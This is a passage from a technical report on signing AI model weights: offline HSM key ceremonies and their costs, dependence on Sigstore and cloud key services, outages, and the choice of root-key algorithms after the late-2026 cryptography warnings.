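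Oxide, a maker of server computers, dealt with unsuitable software by writing its own. It needed a ceremony for its firmware keys and had planned to use Yubico's setup program for the YubiHSM 2. The notes to its replacement, *offline keystore*, give four reasons for abandoning that program:

- The code that divided the backup key among several people relied on a library that its developers had abandoned.
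- The program depended on another component that Yubico hadn't published in the usual package registry.
- It created items on the HSM that Oxide didn't want, and removing them by hand was difficult and error-prone.
- It asked the operator questions along the way, which complicated the ceremony.

Oxide's program creates the wrap key and divides it, without first adding the extra settings that Yubico's program did. This makes it shorter and easier to review, which matters because it handles the complete wrap key. CalyxOS also wrote its own small program for dividing the key, using a library that had already been audited.

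Yubico has since replaced the setup program with YubiHSM Manager, which can run from a script. Publishers starting now can also reuse the code that Oxide and CalyxOS published, so they should need less time. They still have to test it with their own devices and software versions.

### Using an offline root in an emergency

An offline root key takes time to reach. On the evening of 3 May 2019, most Firefox add-ons stopped working. Firefox accepts only signed add-ons, and the intermediate certificate behind nearly all of them had just expired. Mozilla urgently needed to use the root key above that certificate, but the key was in an offline HSM.

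Eric Rescorla, then Firefox's chief technology officer, describes the response in Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage*. Re-signing more than 15,000 add-ons would have taken too long, so Mozilla used the root to issue a new certificate for the same intermediate key. The old signatures were still mathematically valid, and Firefox would accept them once it had the new certificate. The work went as follows:

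1. An engineer drove to the secure site where Mozilla kept the HSM.
2. The team issued a certificate that wasn't quite right, then tried again. Each failed attempt cost an hour or two of testing.
3. Other staff built and tested a small add-on to deliver the new certificate to users' browsers.
4. Mozilla began sending it out at 2:44 a.m., less than nine hours after learning of the problem. Most users received it within another six to 12 hours.

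Rescorla doesn't say how long the drive took, and some of the work happened in parallel, so the offline root may account for only a few of those nine hours. The false starts probably took longer than the drive. A publisher can avoid them by keeping a tested template for each certificate it might need. But it could wait longer than Mozilla did, because assembling three keyholders on a Friday night is harder than sending one engineer.

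Getting a fix to everyone took much longer than issuing the certificate. Mozilla released its last fix on 24 May, three weeks after the outage began. Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* says that 40% to 50% of Firefox users had add-ons and that hundreds of staff and volunteers helped.

*Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) found that Mozilla knew the expiry date and had already generated a replacement certificate. Better reminders alone therefore wouldn't have prevented the outage. The people running the signing servers believed Firefox didn't check expiry dates. The Firefox developers knew it ignored the date on each add-on's own certificate but may not have realized that it still checked the date on the certificate above it. Nobody had tested what would happen when that certificate expired.

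A model publisher can run that test at little cost by setting a spare computer's clock two years ahead and verifying an old release. If the check fails, the publisher needs to add timestamps or change its instructions to users before the certificate expires. It can also use Mozilla's remedy, a new certificate for the same issuing key, which would let it keep its old signatures and replace only the certificate inside each small signature file.

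### What practitioners say about managing keys

These cases come from organizations that chose to write about their problems. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader view, based on interviews with 18 security practitioners from 13 organizations.

Key management was the most common difficulty, raised by ten people from nine organizations. Six mentioned compatibility with other software, and six said people rarely check signatures. Five people from four organizations cited a lack of expertise, and three mentioned the money, time or engineering effort needed to set up signing.

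The researchers use "key management" broadly, to cover creating keys, storing them and getting public keys to users. One manager complained about how earlier teams had handled private keys and how they had made public keys available. An HSM would have helped only with the private keys.

Like the same group's later interviews about Sigstore, these interviews show what kinds of trouble occur but not how common they are. Ten of the 18 people interviewed mentioned key management, but that doesn't mean 56% of companies struggle with it. The researchers recruited first from the organizers of a cloud-software conference, then through personal contacts and recommendations, and 12 of the 30 people they approached didn't take part. Someone who didn't mention keys may also have just talked about other things. The study doesn't report what anyone spent.

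It also adds little independent support to the Sigstore study, because many of the participants are probably the same people. Both studies drew on 13 organizations, and the interviews for this one included questions about signing tools that the researchers kept for separate analysis.

### A budget for 12 releases a year

None of these sources gives a complete cost, so a publisher has to build its own estimate. The estimate below is for a publisher that signs 12 releases a year offline. It keeps the root key in one small HSM and the issuing key in another, with an encrypted backup of the root key. Five people hold shares of the wrap key, and three of them must attend each signing. An operator and a witness bring the total to seven named people. The assumed cost of a staff day is $1,000.

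| Item | Where the figure comes from | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two small HSMs** | Sourced: about $650 each, from CalyxOS's talk | $1,300 | – |
| **Two safes** | Assumed: $1,500 each | $3,000 | – |
| **Laptop, drives and sealed bags** | Assumed | $1,500 | – |
| **Writing the script and testing tools** | Assumed: 30 staff days | $30,000 | – |
| **Outside review** | Sourced: one week, as for CalyxOS. Assumed: the price | $20,000 | – |
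| **Rehearsal and root ceremony** | Assumed: seven people for two days | $14,000 | – |
| **Annual ceremony and recovery drill** | Assumed: seven people for one day | – | $7,000 |
| **Signing 12 releases** | Assumed: 1.5 staff days each | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| **Updates and log reviews** | Assumed: five staff days | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Replacing one keyholder** | Assumed: three staff days | $3,000 | $3,000 |
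| **Total** | | **$95,800** | **$33,000** |

The HSMs make up just over 1% of the first year's cost. Staff time accounts for about 73%.

Two network HSMs would add about $50,000 in the first year and $8,000 in each later year. This assumes $20,000 per device, within the range the CalyxOS team reported, plus larger safes and a support contract at 20% of the purchase price. Network HSMs can sign much faster and serve many computers at once, but a publisher that signs once a month needs neither.

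The 30 days of preparation are the least certain figure. A publisher that reuses tested scripts might need 10 days. One that runs into as many software problems as CalyxOS could need 90, which would raise the first-year total to $155,800, more than choosing the expensive HSMs would.

The 1.5 staff days per release equal 12 hours of work. Two people each spend an hour and a half hashing the files and comparing digests. The operator, the witness and three keyholders each spend an hour and a half in the signing room, and another employee spends the remaining time verifying the result.

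The annual drill restores the root key from its backup. The publisher can do this without a third HSM by holding the drill just before creating a new issuing key, when it can wipe the issuing HSM anyway. But that means wiping one of two similar devices, a step where the Cologne team saw a risk of a mix-up, so a third small HSM, at $650, is worth buying for the drill.

A publisher can save money by moving the issuing key to a cloud key service and keeping only the root offline. If the two digest checks, the approvals and the final verification take half a staff day per release, signing costs $6,000 a year plus about $35 for the cloud keys, instead of $18,000. Keyless signing would also remove the ceremonies, but the publisher would still have to pay someone to check the digests, because that work guards against misuse and is needed wherever the key is kept.

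### Replacing keyholders who leave

The budget allows for one replacement a year because it assumes that 15% of staff leave annually, or about one of the seven named people. At that rate, there is a 56% chance that at least one of the five shareholders will leave within a year (1 − 0.85⁵). If the publisher never replaced anyone, it could no longer count on restoring its backup once fewer than three of the original five remained. The chance of that would be 29% after three years and 60% after five.

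*Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (Schorlemmer, Burmane and colleagues, 2024) also notes that staff turnover makes private keys harder to manage. Each person who leaves may take a complete copy of a key stored in a file, as CalyxOS feared. If the key is instead split into shares with a quorum of three, one former employee's share reveals nothing about it, so the publisher can keep its root key and avoid asking every user to install a new one.

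Three old shares still work together, so the risk grows as more holders leave. When a holder leaves, the publisher should withdraw their login and building access that day. At the next annual ceremony, it should issue new shares to all five holders and destroy the old ones.

If the departing employee could have copied the complete wrap key, for example while alone with the ceremony laptop, issuing new shares isn't enough. The publisher has to create a new wrap key and re-encrypt its backups. If that person could also have reached the old backups, the publisher may have to replace the root key too. Having a second person in the room costs much less than either replacement.

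### How many releases offline signing can handle

Each signing session in this budget takes 1.5 staff days, so monthly sessions take 18 days a year and weekly ones 78. Daily signing on 250 working days would take 375 staff days, or one and a half full-time employees. A publisher could afford the staff, but keyholders with other jobs would probably start approving digests without checking them.

The number of sessions matters more than the number of releases, since a group that has already assembled can sign five manifests almost as easily as one. But the publisher may need extra sessions for corrections. If it fixes a configuration file the day after a release, the manifest changes and needs a new signature. A publisher with 12 releases a year could easily need 20 sessions.

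CalyxOS shows that a small team can sign more than once a month. It had planned to sign every one to three months, but it published a security update (CalyxOS, August 2026) on 7 August and a feature update (CalyxOS, August 2026) three weeks later. In November, CalyxOS (2026) released two versions four days apart. The team said early in the year that it would sign by hand and connect the HSM only when needed. However, its quorum is for restoring the wrap key, and an operator can sign without one. A publisher that wants three people present at every signature will find it harder to keep this pace.

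Offline signing with a quorum is reasonable for up to about one session a week. If releases require more sessions than that, or regularly can't wait a few days for the next one, the publisher should move the issuing key to a connected HSM or a cloud key service. The root key can stay offline at any release rate.

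## What each arrangement makes a publisher depend on

Cloud key services and keyless signing save staff time, but they let outside companies decide whether a publisher can sign. The main argument for keeping a durable key in the publisher's own HSM is that it avoids this dependence.

The argument applies mostly to new releases. Under all three arrangements, users can check old signatures without anyone's help if they have saved the right files:

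| Arrangement | Who can stop the publisher from signing? | Who could sign in its name? | Who must still exist for users to check an old signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own HSM, own root** | Its own staff, by losing the PINs, shares or backups | Anyone who can unlock the HSM, or a manufacturer that built in a back door | Nobody. Users need the publisher's root certificate. |
| **Cloud key service** | The provider, or an administrator who deletes the key | Anyone with permission to sign, or a provider's insider who gets around its controls | Nobody. Users need the public key or root certificate. |
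| **Keyless signing** | The identity provider or Sigstore | Whoever controls the publisher's account, the identity provider or Sigstore's certificate authority | Nobody. Users need Sigstore's trust root. |

In the first two rows, users may also need the timestamp authority's certificate, because the issuing key's certificate may have expired.

The arrangements differ more in how a publisher recovers after a provider locks it out. With an offline root above a cloud-held key, the publisher certifies a new key at another provider, and users change nothing. With keyless signing, the publisher can open an account elsewhere, but users must update their checks, which name the old account and login service. For Python 3.11.0, the official instructions in *Sigstore Information* have users specify a release manager's python.org address and Google's login service. If the release manager logged in through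 another company, the check would fail even with the same address.

Keyless signing therefore relies on a long-lived identity too. The identity is an account name, and an outside company controls access to it.

### Python's case for giving up its own keys

Python's developers debated this dependence in public in 2024. The project had signed its releases since at least 2001 with PGP, a system in which people manage their own long-lived keys. It added Sigstore signatures in 2022 (Brockmeier 2024, *Python PGP proposal poses packaging puzzles*). In *PEP 761* (2024), Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, proposed that the project stop making PGP signatures from version 3.14.

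Larson's main reason was the burden on release managers, who are typically volunteers. Each looks after several versions of Python and has to protect a PGP key for seven years or more. With Sigstore, they only have to click a button and log in. Larson also argued that offering both PGP and Sigstore signatures gave users little reason to switch, which slowed the addition of Sigstore to the software that checks signatures.

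Larson acknowledged that Sigstore relies more on central services. But he wrote that Python's development already depended on some of them, and that the others had more resources to look after keys than any single release manager.

That is a good argument for Python, where the alternative was a volunteer's personal key, but it is weaker for a model publisher that can maintain an HSM, a backup and a quorum.

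In the forum thread *PEP 761*, one participant suggested a compromise in which an automated system would sign every release with one project key. Another objected that anyone with access to a shared key can sign, and users can't tell who did. They added that even GitHub had twice failed to properly replace the signing key for its command-line tool.

A third participant, in the *PEP 761* thread's second half, described a large open-source project that already works this way:

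1. Administrators keep a master key encrypted, in a place that only they can reach, and replace it twice a year.
2. They export a key that can only sign and encrypt it so that only isolated release jobs can use it.
3. The old master key signs the new one, as does the administrator who created it. Users can follow these signatures from one key to the next.
4. Tests confirm that the change hasn't broken the release system.

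This participant still thought Sigstore made sense for Python, which probably had too few administrators to run such a system. A publisher with nobody to maintain a durable key may therefore be safer relying on Sigstore.

### The Linux distributions' objections

Linux distributions download Python's source code and build their own packages from it. Miro Hrončok, who maintains Python for the Fedora distribution, explained in Larson's earlier thread, *Pre-PEP discussion*, that Fedora checks the signature during the build, with no internet access. Sigstore's Python tool couldn't yet do this fully. It also needed 18 other packages, which created a circular problem:

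1. Fedora receives the source code for a new version of Python.
2. Sigstore's tool can't run on that version until Fedora has built Python and the 18 packages.
3. Fedora might therefore have to switch off the signature check, possibly for weeks.
4. If the source code is malicious, the resulting Python will later run the tool and can fake its results.

Larson suggested versions of the tool written in Go, which don't need Python. Fedora would still have to build one itself, since it doesn't allow downloaded programs to run during a build. Model users don't have this problem, because the verification tool doesn't depend on the weights it checks.

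The offline problem was easier to solve. A request for offline checking had been open for 18 months, and the Python tool gained the feature 15 days after Larson started the first thread. This fits his view that people would find and fix the obstacles only if distributions tried to use Sigstore.

A Gentoo developer asked how offline users would learn that a signature was no longer trustworthy. Gentoo regularly updates its saved PGP keys, so it finds out when someone revokes one. A supporter of the proposal replied that users can update Sigstore's trust root in the same way. But the trust root covers only Sigstore's own keys, since the certificates for individual signatures expire within minutes. If a thief uses a publisher's account to sign a poisoned model, users won't find out by updating the trust root, so the publisher has to warn them separately, for example with a signed list of approved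 digests.

Debian's case weakens the argument for keeping PGP, because independence from outside companies does little for users who don't verify signatures. Debian developer Stefano Rivera admitted that Debian hadn't been checking Python's PGP signatures, because the package maintainers had never set up the check or hadn't thought it important.

This dependence came up on openSUSE's mailing list when Cepl (2024), in *python devs are planning to stop signing with gpg*, asked whether the distribution should adopt Sigstore too. Michal Suchánek replied that one developer's key is easy to steal but not worth much, while a central service is a single, very valuable target. The failures he listed included a break-in that nobody noticed at first, which would cast doubt on everything signed in the previous weeks or months.

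Johannes Segitz of SUSE thought that logging in to a service was less secure than using a properly stored key. But he pointed out that a file can carry several signatures, and he favoured adding Sigstore without dropping PGP. Sam James of Gentoo also asked for both, for at least one more release cycle.

Python's Steering Council approved the proposal on 6 November 2024. Versions up to 3.13 keep their PGP signatures until support ends, which for 3.13 is October 2029. The change took effect when a new release manager took over, because users would have needed a new PGP key then anyway. A model publisher could likewise wait to change its signing method until its issuing key is due for replacement.

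Adoption has been uneven since then. The hosting company Heroku moved its checks to Sigstore in October 2025 because Python 3.14 left it no alternative (edmorley, 2025). Gentoo's packages for Python 3.14 and later use a saved copy of the trust root (Gentoo, *sec-keys/sigstore-trusted-root*). AlmaLinux's build recipe for Python 3.14.2 contains no signature check and no explanation for leaving it out. A model publisher that drops one kind of signature should therefore find out whether its main users can check the other.

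### Checking a keyless signature offline

To check the 1 TB release from the earlier example on an isolated machine, a user would do the following:

1. While online, download the 80 files, the signature file, the verification tool and Sigstore's trust root. Note which account and login service should have signed.
2. Move everything to the isolated machine.
3. Turn off trust root updates and direct the tool to the saved copy.
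4. Run the check, which otherwise works as it does online.

This works even if Google and Sigstore are offline or no longer exist. Gentoo's *sigstore trusted root 0 p20241016.ebuild* tests the same method by checking the signature on Python 3.13.0 with a saved trust root.

However, the saved trust root becomes outdated if Sigstore replaces its keys, because it can't verify signatures made after the change. Larson expected this only in rare events such as a break-in, but in early 2026, Sigstore (2026) was preparing to make a new version of its public log the default and asking people to update their software. A user who saved the trust root in 2024 will probably need a new copy to check signatures in that log.

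With a durable root, one saved certificate is enough to verify every release until the root expires. This is a modest advantage for isolated users, since they have to bring in each new model from outside anyway and can update the trust root at the same time.

### What a self-held key still depends on

A publisher with its own HSM depends on the manufacturer for security updates, spare parts and the software module that connects the device to other programs. If the manufacturer closes or refuses to deal with the publisher, the HSM will keep signing, so the publisher has time to respond. But the publisher may be unable to restore its backup on another company's device, because manufacturers' backup formats often differ. A publisher that wants to be independent should buy a spare HSM of the same model and keep a copy of the software module.

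A publisher that uses a commercial certificate depends more immediately on the certificate authority, which can revoke the certificate within a day. DigiCert did this after its 2026 breach, and the certificates it revoked included some that attackers weren't known to have obtained. The authority can also decline to renew a certificate, which leaves the publisher at most 460 days until the current one expires. The publisher would still have the private key, but software that requires a valid certificate would reject its new signatures.

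Platform owners have similar power. Steve Dower, a Python developer, called PGP signatures on the Windows and macOS versions redundant because those systems have their own signatures. So Python already relied on platform owners' rules for many of its users. No operating system requires a signature on model weights, so a model publisher can avoid this dependence by using its own root.

A publisher that holds its own signing key still needs somewhere to publish. If it loses its Hugging Face account, it can upload the weights elsewhere, and users can check that they are genuine. Keyless signing allows this too, if the publisher can still log in to the signing account. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article warned against signing with the same GitHub account that publishes the software. Whoever takes over that account can replace the files and sign the replacements, while the publisher loses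 the ability to update the files or sign new ones.

### Running a private Sigstore

Sigstore's public log is only the default, although Funk (2025), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, had the impression that Sigstore requires a central log. Anderson describes the public service as a community-run default, comparable to Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates. An organization can run its own copies of Fulcio and Rekor and connect them to its own login service, so no outside company can refuse it a certificate.

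According to Sigstore's records, its public service needs a database, software that maintains the log, and engineers on call. Sigstore's *Database migration* describes how the team had to take the service down to upgrade the database. If a private system took two staff days a month to run, it would cost $24,000 a year at the earlier assumed rate of $1,000 a day. The complete offline arrangement in the earlier budget costs $33,000 a year after the first year. The new version of the log should be cheaper to run, but the publisher would still have to update and monitor it.

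The private system also needs long-lived keys for its certificate authority and log, and every user has to install its trust root. The publisher would again need HSMs, backups and probably a key ceremony, which keyless signing was supposed to make unnecessary. The publisher's administrators would control the log and could rewrite it unless outsiders kept copies.

A company that signs thousands of internal builds a week might find this worthwhile, because employees could sign with their normal logins. For a publisher with 12 releases a year, an HSM and an offline root provide the same independence with much less software.

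### How long the outages last

Sigstore's recorded outages were mostly short. In December 2023, signing through the public log was disrupted for about an hour (Sigstore's *Rekor disruptions caused by Trillian issues* (2023)). On 8 August 2024, a locked database stopped Sigstore from issuing certificates, and an engineer had to fix it by hand (Sigstore's *Previous incidents* (2024)). In early 2026, the team was working to run the service from several regions to reduce the effect of a local fault.

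Services that build on Sigstore have had longer interruptions. Starting on 15 October 2025, RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby language, couldn't accept packages with signed statements of origin. RubyGems and Sigstore's team were still working on the problem on 17 October, according to IsDown's *Outage in RubyGems* (2025). The notice doesn't identify who was at fault.

Cloud and login services fail too. Google Cloud lists an August 2023 incident that affected its system for checking customers' permissions, which a cloud key service relies on, for more than six hours. On 12 June 2025, a faulty policy change caused errors across Google's cloud products. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that its own services were disrupted for just under three hours. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the failing code had never run during the gradual rollout. The fault affected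 more than one region, which is a reason to keep the spare key with a different provider.

Logins can also fail when the identity provider isn't at fault. On the same day, customers couldn't use their Google accounts to log in to Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, because of a problem with a storage system that Cloudflare's login page depended on (Cloudflare, 2025).

The longest completed outage among these was at DigiCert, a certificate authority. Signatures through its hosted signing service failed from 8 to 11 May 2026, according to IsDown's *Outage in PKIsigning* (2026). The service was for durable keys, so a publisher with a durable key can still face outages if another company holds it.

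A publisher that signs monthly can usually wait out a three-day outage. An outage matters more if it coincides with an urgent fix or an announced launch, but the publisher can avoid most of that risk by signing a few days early. Outages alone are therefore a weak reason to buy an HSM.

### Losing an account for good

A permanent refusal of service is more serious, because waiting doesn't help. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US government imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected, but did not explain exactly how that happened.

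These claims are compatible, since one official can lose an account while the organization keeps its service. The case shows that a person can lose an important account for political reasons, without a technical failure or a mistake of their own. It involved email, not a signing account, and a single case can't show how common such losses are.

Keyless signatures tied to one employee are the most exposed to this. They can also cause confusion during a routine substitution. A Python release manager recalled this happening when standing in for a colleague, because the Sigstore signatures carried the wrong person's name. A model publisher should sign with an account that belongs to the organization, which protects it if one employee is sanctioned or leaves, but not if the provider refuses to serve the whole organization.

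The publisher can also prepare a second way to sign, as Segitz suggested, but has to tell users whether one valid signature is enough or they should require both. Suppose that in a given year each method has a 1% chance of becoming unavailable and a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the other:

| What users accept | Chance that the publisher can't sign | Chance that an attacker can forge a release |
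|---|---|---|
| **Either signature** | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| **Only both together** | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |

Accepting either signature lets the publisher keep releasing after losing one account, but an attacker needs to compromise only one of the two. Requiring both forces an attacker to compromise both accounts, but if the publisher permanently loses one, it can't release anything until users change their settings.

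An offline root avoids this trade-off for most lockouts, because the publisher can replace the issuing key or cloud provider beneath it. The publisher can still record its signatures in Sigstore's public log. If users treat the log entry as optional evidence, Sigstore can't stop a release.

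## How long one release key can stay trustworthy

An offline root key can outlast any one provider, but it can be trusted only while its signature scheme remains secure. HSMs, key ceremonies and quorums protect the private key only if nobody can compute it from the public key, which the publisher distributes for years. An attacker who could compute it could sign poisoned models without using the HSM, so the HSM's log would not show those signatures.

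### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them, but they don't affect the post-quantum standards. The two companies are keeping their methods secret. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie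 Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

The NSA also published guidance for national security systems, the US government's most sensitive networks. It told operators to find and remove several algorithms, including some widely used to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA doesn't claim anyone has broken or weakened these algorithms.

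The details matter to model publishers because the algorithms to look for include Ed25519 and Sigstore's usual choice, ECDSA on the P-256 curve. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) quotes the NSA's advice to use at least 3,072-bit RSA or the larger P-384 curve for root keys. The NSA accepts RSA-2048 only where older equipment needs it.

Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the Go language, infers that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA-3072, so the new list might look the same even if nobody had found an attack. This is a good objection to Valsorda's inference, but it doesn't show that P-256 is safe.

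*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several other claims with even less evidence. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusts that P-256 was broken.

The claim that RSA-2048 has been completely broken is a rumor. No agency has named RSA, and the NSA would probably stop allowing RSA-2048, even for old equipment, if anyone could easily forge its signatures. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) attributes such fears to the lack of official detail. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

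The behavior of the companies that know the details is probably better evidence than the rumors. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. They evidently think they can wait months but not years. A model publisher with a P-256 root should therefore replace it in 2027, at a ceremony it has time to rehearse.

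### Deadlines that fall within a ten-year key's life

The US government had already set dates for retiring RSA and elliptic curves, mainly because a large quantum computer could break both. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, a White House executive order of 22 June 2026, requires federal agencies to use post-quantum signatures on their high-value and high-impact systems by 31 December 2031.

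National security systems have a separate timetable. According to *CNSA 2.0*, a guide to the NSA's rules, these systems should already prefer post-quantum signatures on software and must use them exclusively by 2030. Software comes first partly because the code that checks a device's firmware is hard to change after the device ships.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's general plan. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), so people may still use them but accept some risk, and will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). NIST may soon move these dates earlier, since Soghoian reports that it has promised a more aggressive timetable.

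If a publisher creates an RSA-3072 root in January 2027, a ten-year certificate would outlast NIST's approval of the algorithm by a year, and a 20-year certificate would outlast it by 11 years. NIST's rules don't bind a company that simply gives its weights away, but agencies and their contractors use open-weight models too, and they may have to reject a signature that the publisher still considers valid.

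### Choosing an algorithm for a new root

The main candidates rest on different mathematical problems:

| Scheme | Signature size in bytes | What has to stay infeasible | Main drawback for a root |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RSA-3072 or larger** | 384 or more | Factoring a very large number | A large quantum computer could do it |
| **ECDSA on P-384** | 96 | Finding *d* from the point d·G | A large quantum computer could do it |
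| **ML-DSA** | 2,420 to 4,627 | Solving certain problems on structured lattices | Cryptographers have studied it for less time |
| **SLH-DSA** | 7,856 to 49,856 | Defeating a hash function | Few HSMs and cloud services offer it |
| **LMS** | About 900, for a key with 1,024 signatures | Defeating a hash function | Reusing a one-time key can permit forgery |
| **XMSS** | 2,500, for a key with 1,024 signatures | Defeating a hash function | Reusing a one-time key can permit forgery |

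The sizes come from the standards. For ML-DSA, they are larger than the 1 to 2 KB given in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget director's memo to federal agencies.

Larger RSA and elliptic-curve keys are harder for ordinary computers to break. The best general attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and on P-384 about 2¹⁹². Larger keys help much less against a quantum computer, because the work it needs grows slowly with key size. Vought expects that a quantum computer capable of breaking these keys could appear within a decade. RSA-3072 and P-384 are therefore only temporary solutions for a root key that has to last that long.

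The usual complaint about SLH-DSA is that its signatures are large, and the guide gives this as one reason the NSA excluded it from national security systems. But Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, recommends it as a hedge in case lattice schemes fail. Size is a problem for a website that sends a signature with every connection, but the largest SLH-DSA signature is one 20-millionth the size of the 1 TB release in the earlier example. SLH-DSA is also slow to sign, which hardly matters for a root key that signs once a year.

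Hash-based schemes have another advantage for model publishers, whose manifests already depend on a hash function. Anyone who found a practical way to make a poisoned file match a given SHA-256 digest could replace the weights, whichever algorithm had signed the manifest. Signing with SLH-DSA, LMS or XMSS therefore adds almost no new cryptographic assumptions, whereas ML-DSA also relies on lattice problems being hard to solve.

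### What Anthropic found about lattices

That second assumption came into question on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published AI-generated results on lattice cryptography. These results are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses whose existence the agencies announced two days later.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice schemes rely on problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given location, which is very hard with only an awkward description of the grid. ML-DSA uses *structured* lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes keys shorter and computation faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore this pattern. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern.

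The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, examined the findings before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is an expression that grows with k. To see why this worried cryptographers, ignore k and take the simplest function of this kind, n^(log₂ n). For blocks of size 256, it gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴ steps. For blocks of size 512, it gives 512⁹, or 2⁸¹. Doubling the block size makes the attack about 131,000 times slower. If the work grew exponentially, as 2ⁿ, the same change would make it 2²⁵⁶ times slower.

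The real attack is far slower than this simplified version because of k and the factors left out. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-DSA-44, the weakest version, this way. ML-DSA also keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by increasing k, which makes this attack harder.

NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Ryan advises organizations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now. Anthropic was more cautious, and wrote that its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, though nobody knows whether the improvements will make the versions people use easier to break. CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and making each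 scheme easy to replace.

These views are compatible because they concern different periods. A publisher that replaces its issuing key every year can reasonably use ML-DSA-87, the highest ML-DSA level and the only one the NSA accepts, and change algorithms at the next ceremony if the attack improves. A root key that has to last ten years gives researchers much longer to improve the attack, so SLH-DSA is the safer choice if the publisher can find an HSM that supports it.

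### How restoring a backup can permit forgery

LMS and XMSS rely on the same assumption as SLH-DSA but have much smaller signatures, and the NSA recommends them for firmware. Their weakness is that they use one-time keys, each of which can safely sign only once. A tree of hashes combines these keys under a single public key that users save. A tree with ten levels holds 1,024 one-time keys, enough for 20 signatures a year for 51 years.

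A toy version that signs one number from 0 to 15 shows why a signer must not reuse a one-time key. The signer picks two secret values, A and B, hashes each 15 times and publishes the results. Anyone who has a value can compute later hashes from it but cannot feasibly recover earlier values.

1. To sign the number 9, the signer releases A hashed 9 times and B hashed 6 times, since 15 − 9 = 6.
2. A user hashes the first value 6 more times and the second 9 more times, and checks that both match the published results.
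3. A forger who wants to change the 9 to a 12 can easily hash A three more times. But the forger also needs B hashed only 3 times and has it hashed 6 times, so the forgery fails.
4. The signer then makes the mistake of signing the number 4 with the same key, which releases A hashed 4 times and B hashed 11 times.
5. The forger now has A from step 4 of its chain onward and B from step 6 onward, and can sign any number from 4 to 9.

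A real one-time key has dozens of these chains. A forger must try many variations of a poisoned release to find one whose digest fits the values already revealed, but an ordinary computer can do that search.

An HSM avoids reuse by counting the keys it has used. Restoring a backup can turn that counter back, even if nobody steals a key or breaks a rule of the ceremony. Suppose a publisher backs up its HSM in January, when the next unused key is number 13. It signs five releases from February to June with keys 13 to 17, and then the HSM fails. Staff restore the January backup, and the July release uses key 13 again. Both signatures verify normally and are public, so anyone who compares the February and July signature files can start trying to forge a signature.

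NIST Special Publication 800-208, which sets the rules for LMS and XMSS, prevents reuse of one-time keys by requiring the HSM to generate the keys itself and never export them, even in encrypted form. This forbids ordinary HSM backups, which are exports encrypted under a wrap key, so a publisher that follows the rules has no protection against losing the device. PTI, which keeps copies of the DNS root key at two sites, couldn't do the same with an LMS key.

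NIST's workaround splits the tree across several devices. One HSM holds a top tree and uses it to sign the public keys of smaller trees, each created inside a different HSM. The devices share no one-time keys, so if one fails, the publisher continues with another, and users keep the same public key. The top HSM has to sign enough spare trees at the start, because nobody can restore it either.

A tree of trees is a multi-tree scheme, and according to the guide, the NSA approves only single-tree versions. A publisher with national security customers could instead have its root certify a separate single-tree issuing key in each HSM. That protects against losing an issuing key, but the publisher still needs a way to back up the root. SLH-DSA and ML-DSA don't use a counter, so the publisher can back up their keys in the ordinary way. They are better choices for a model root unless the publisher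 specifically needs small hash-based signatures.

### When the hardware reaches its end first

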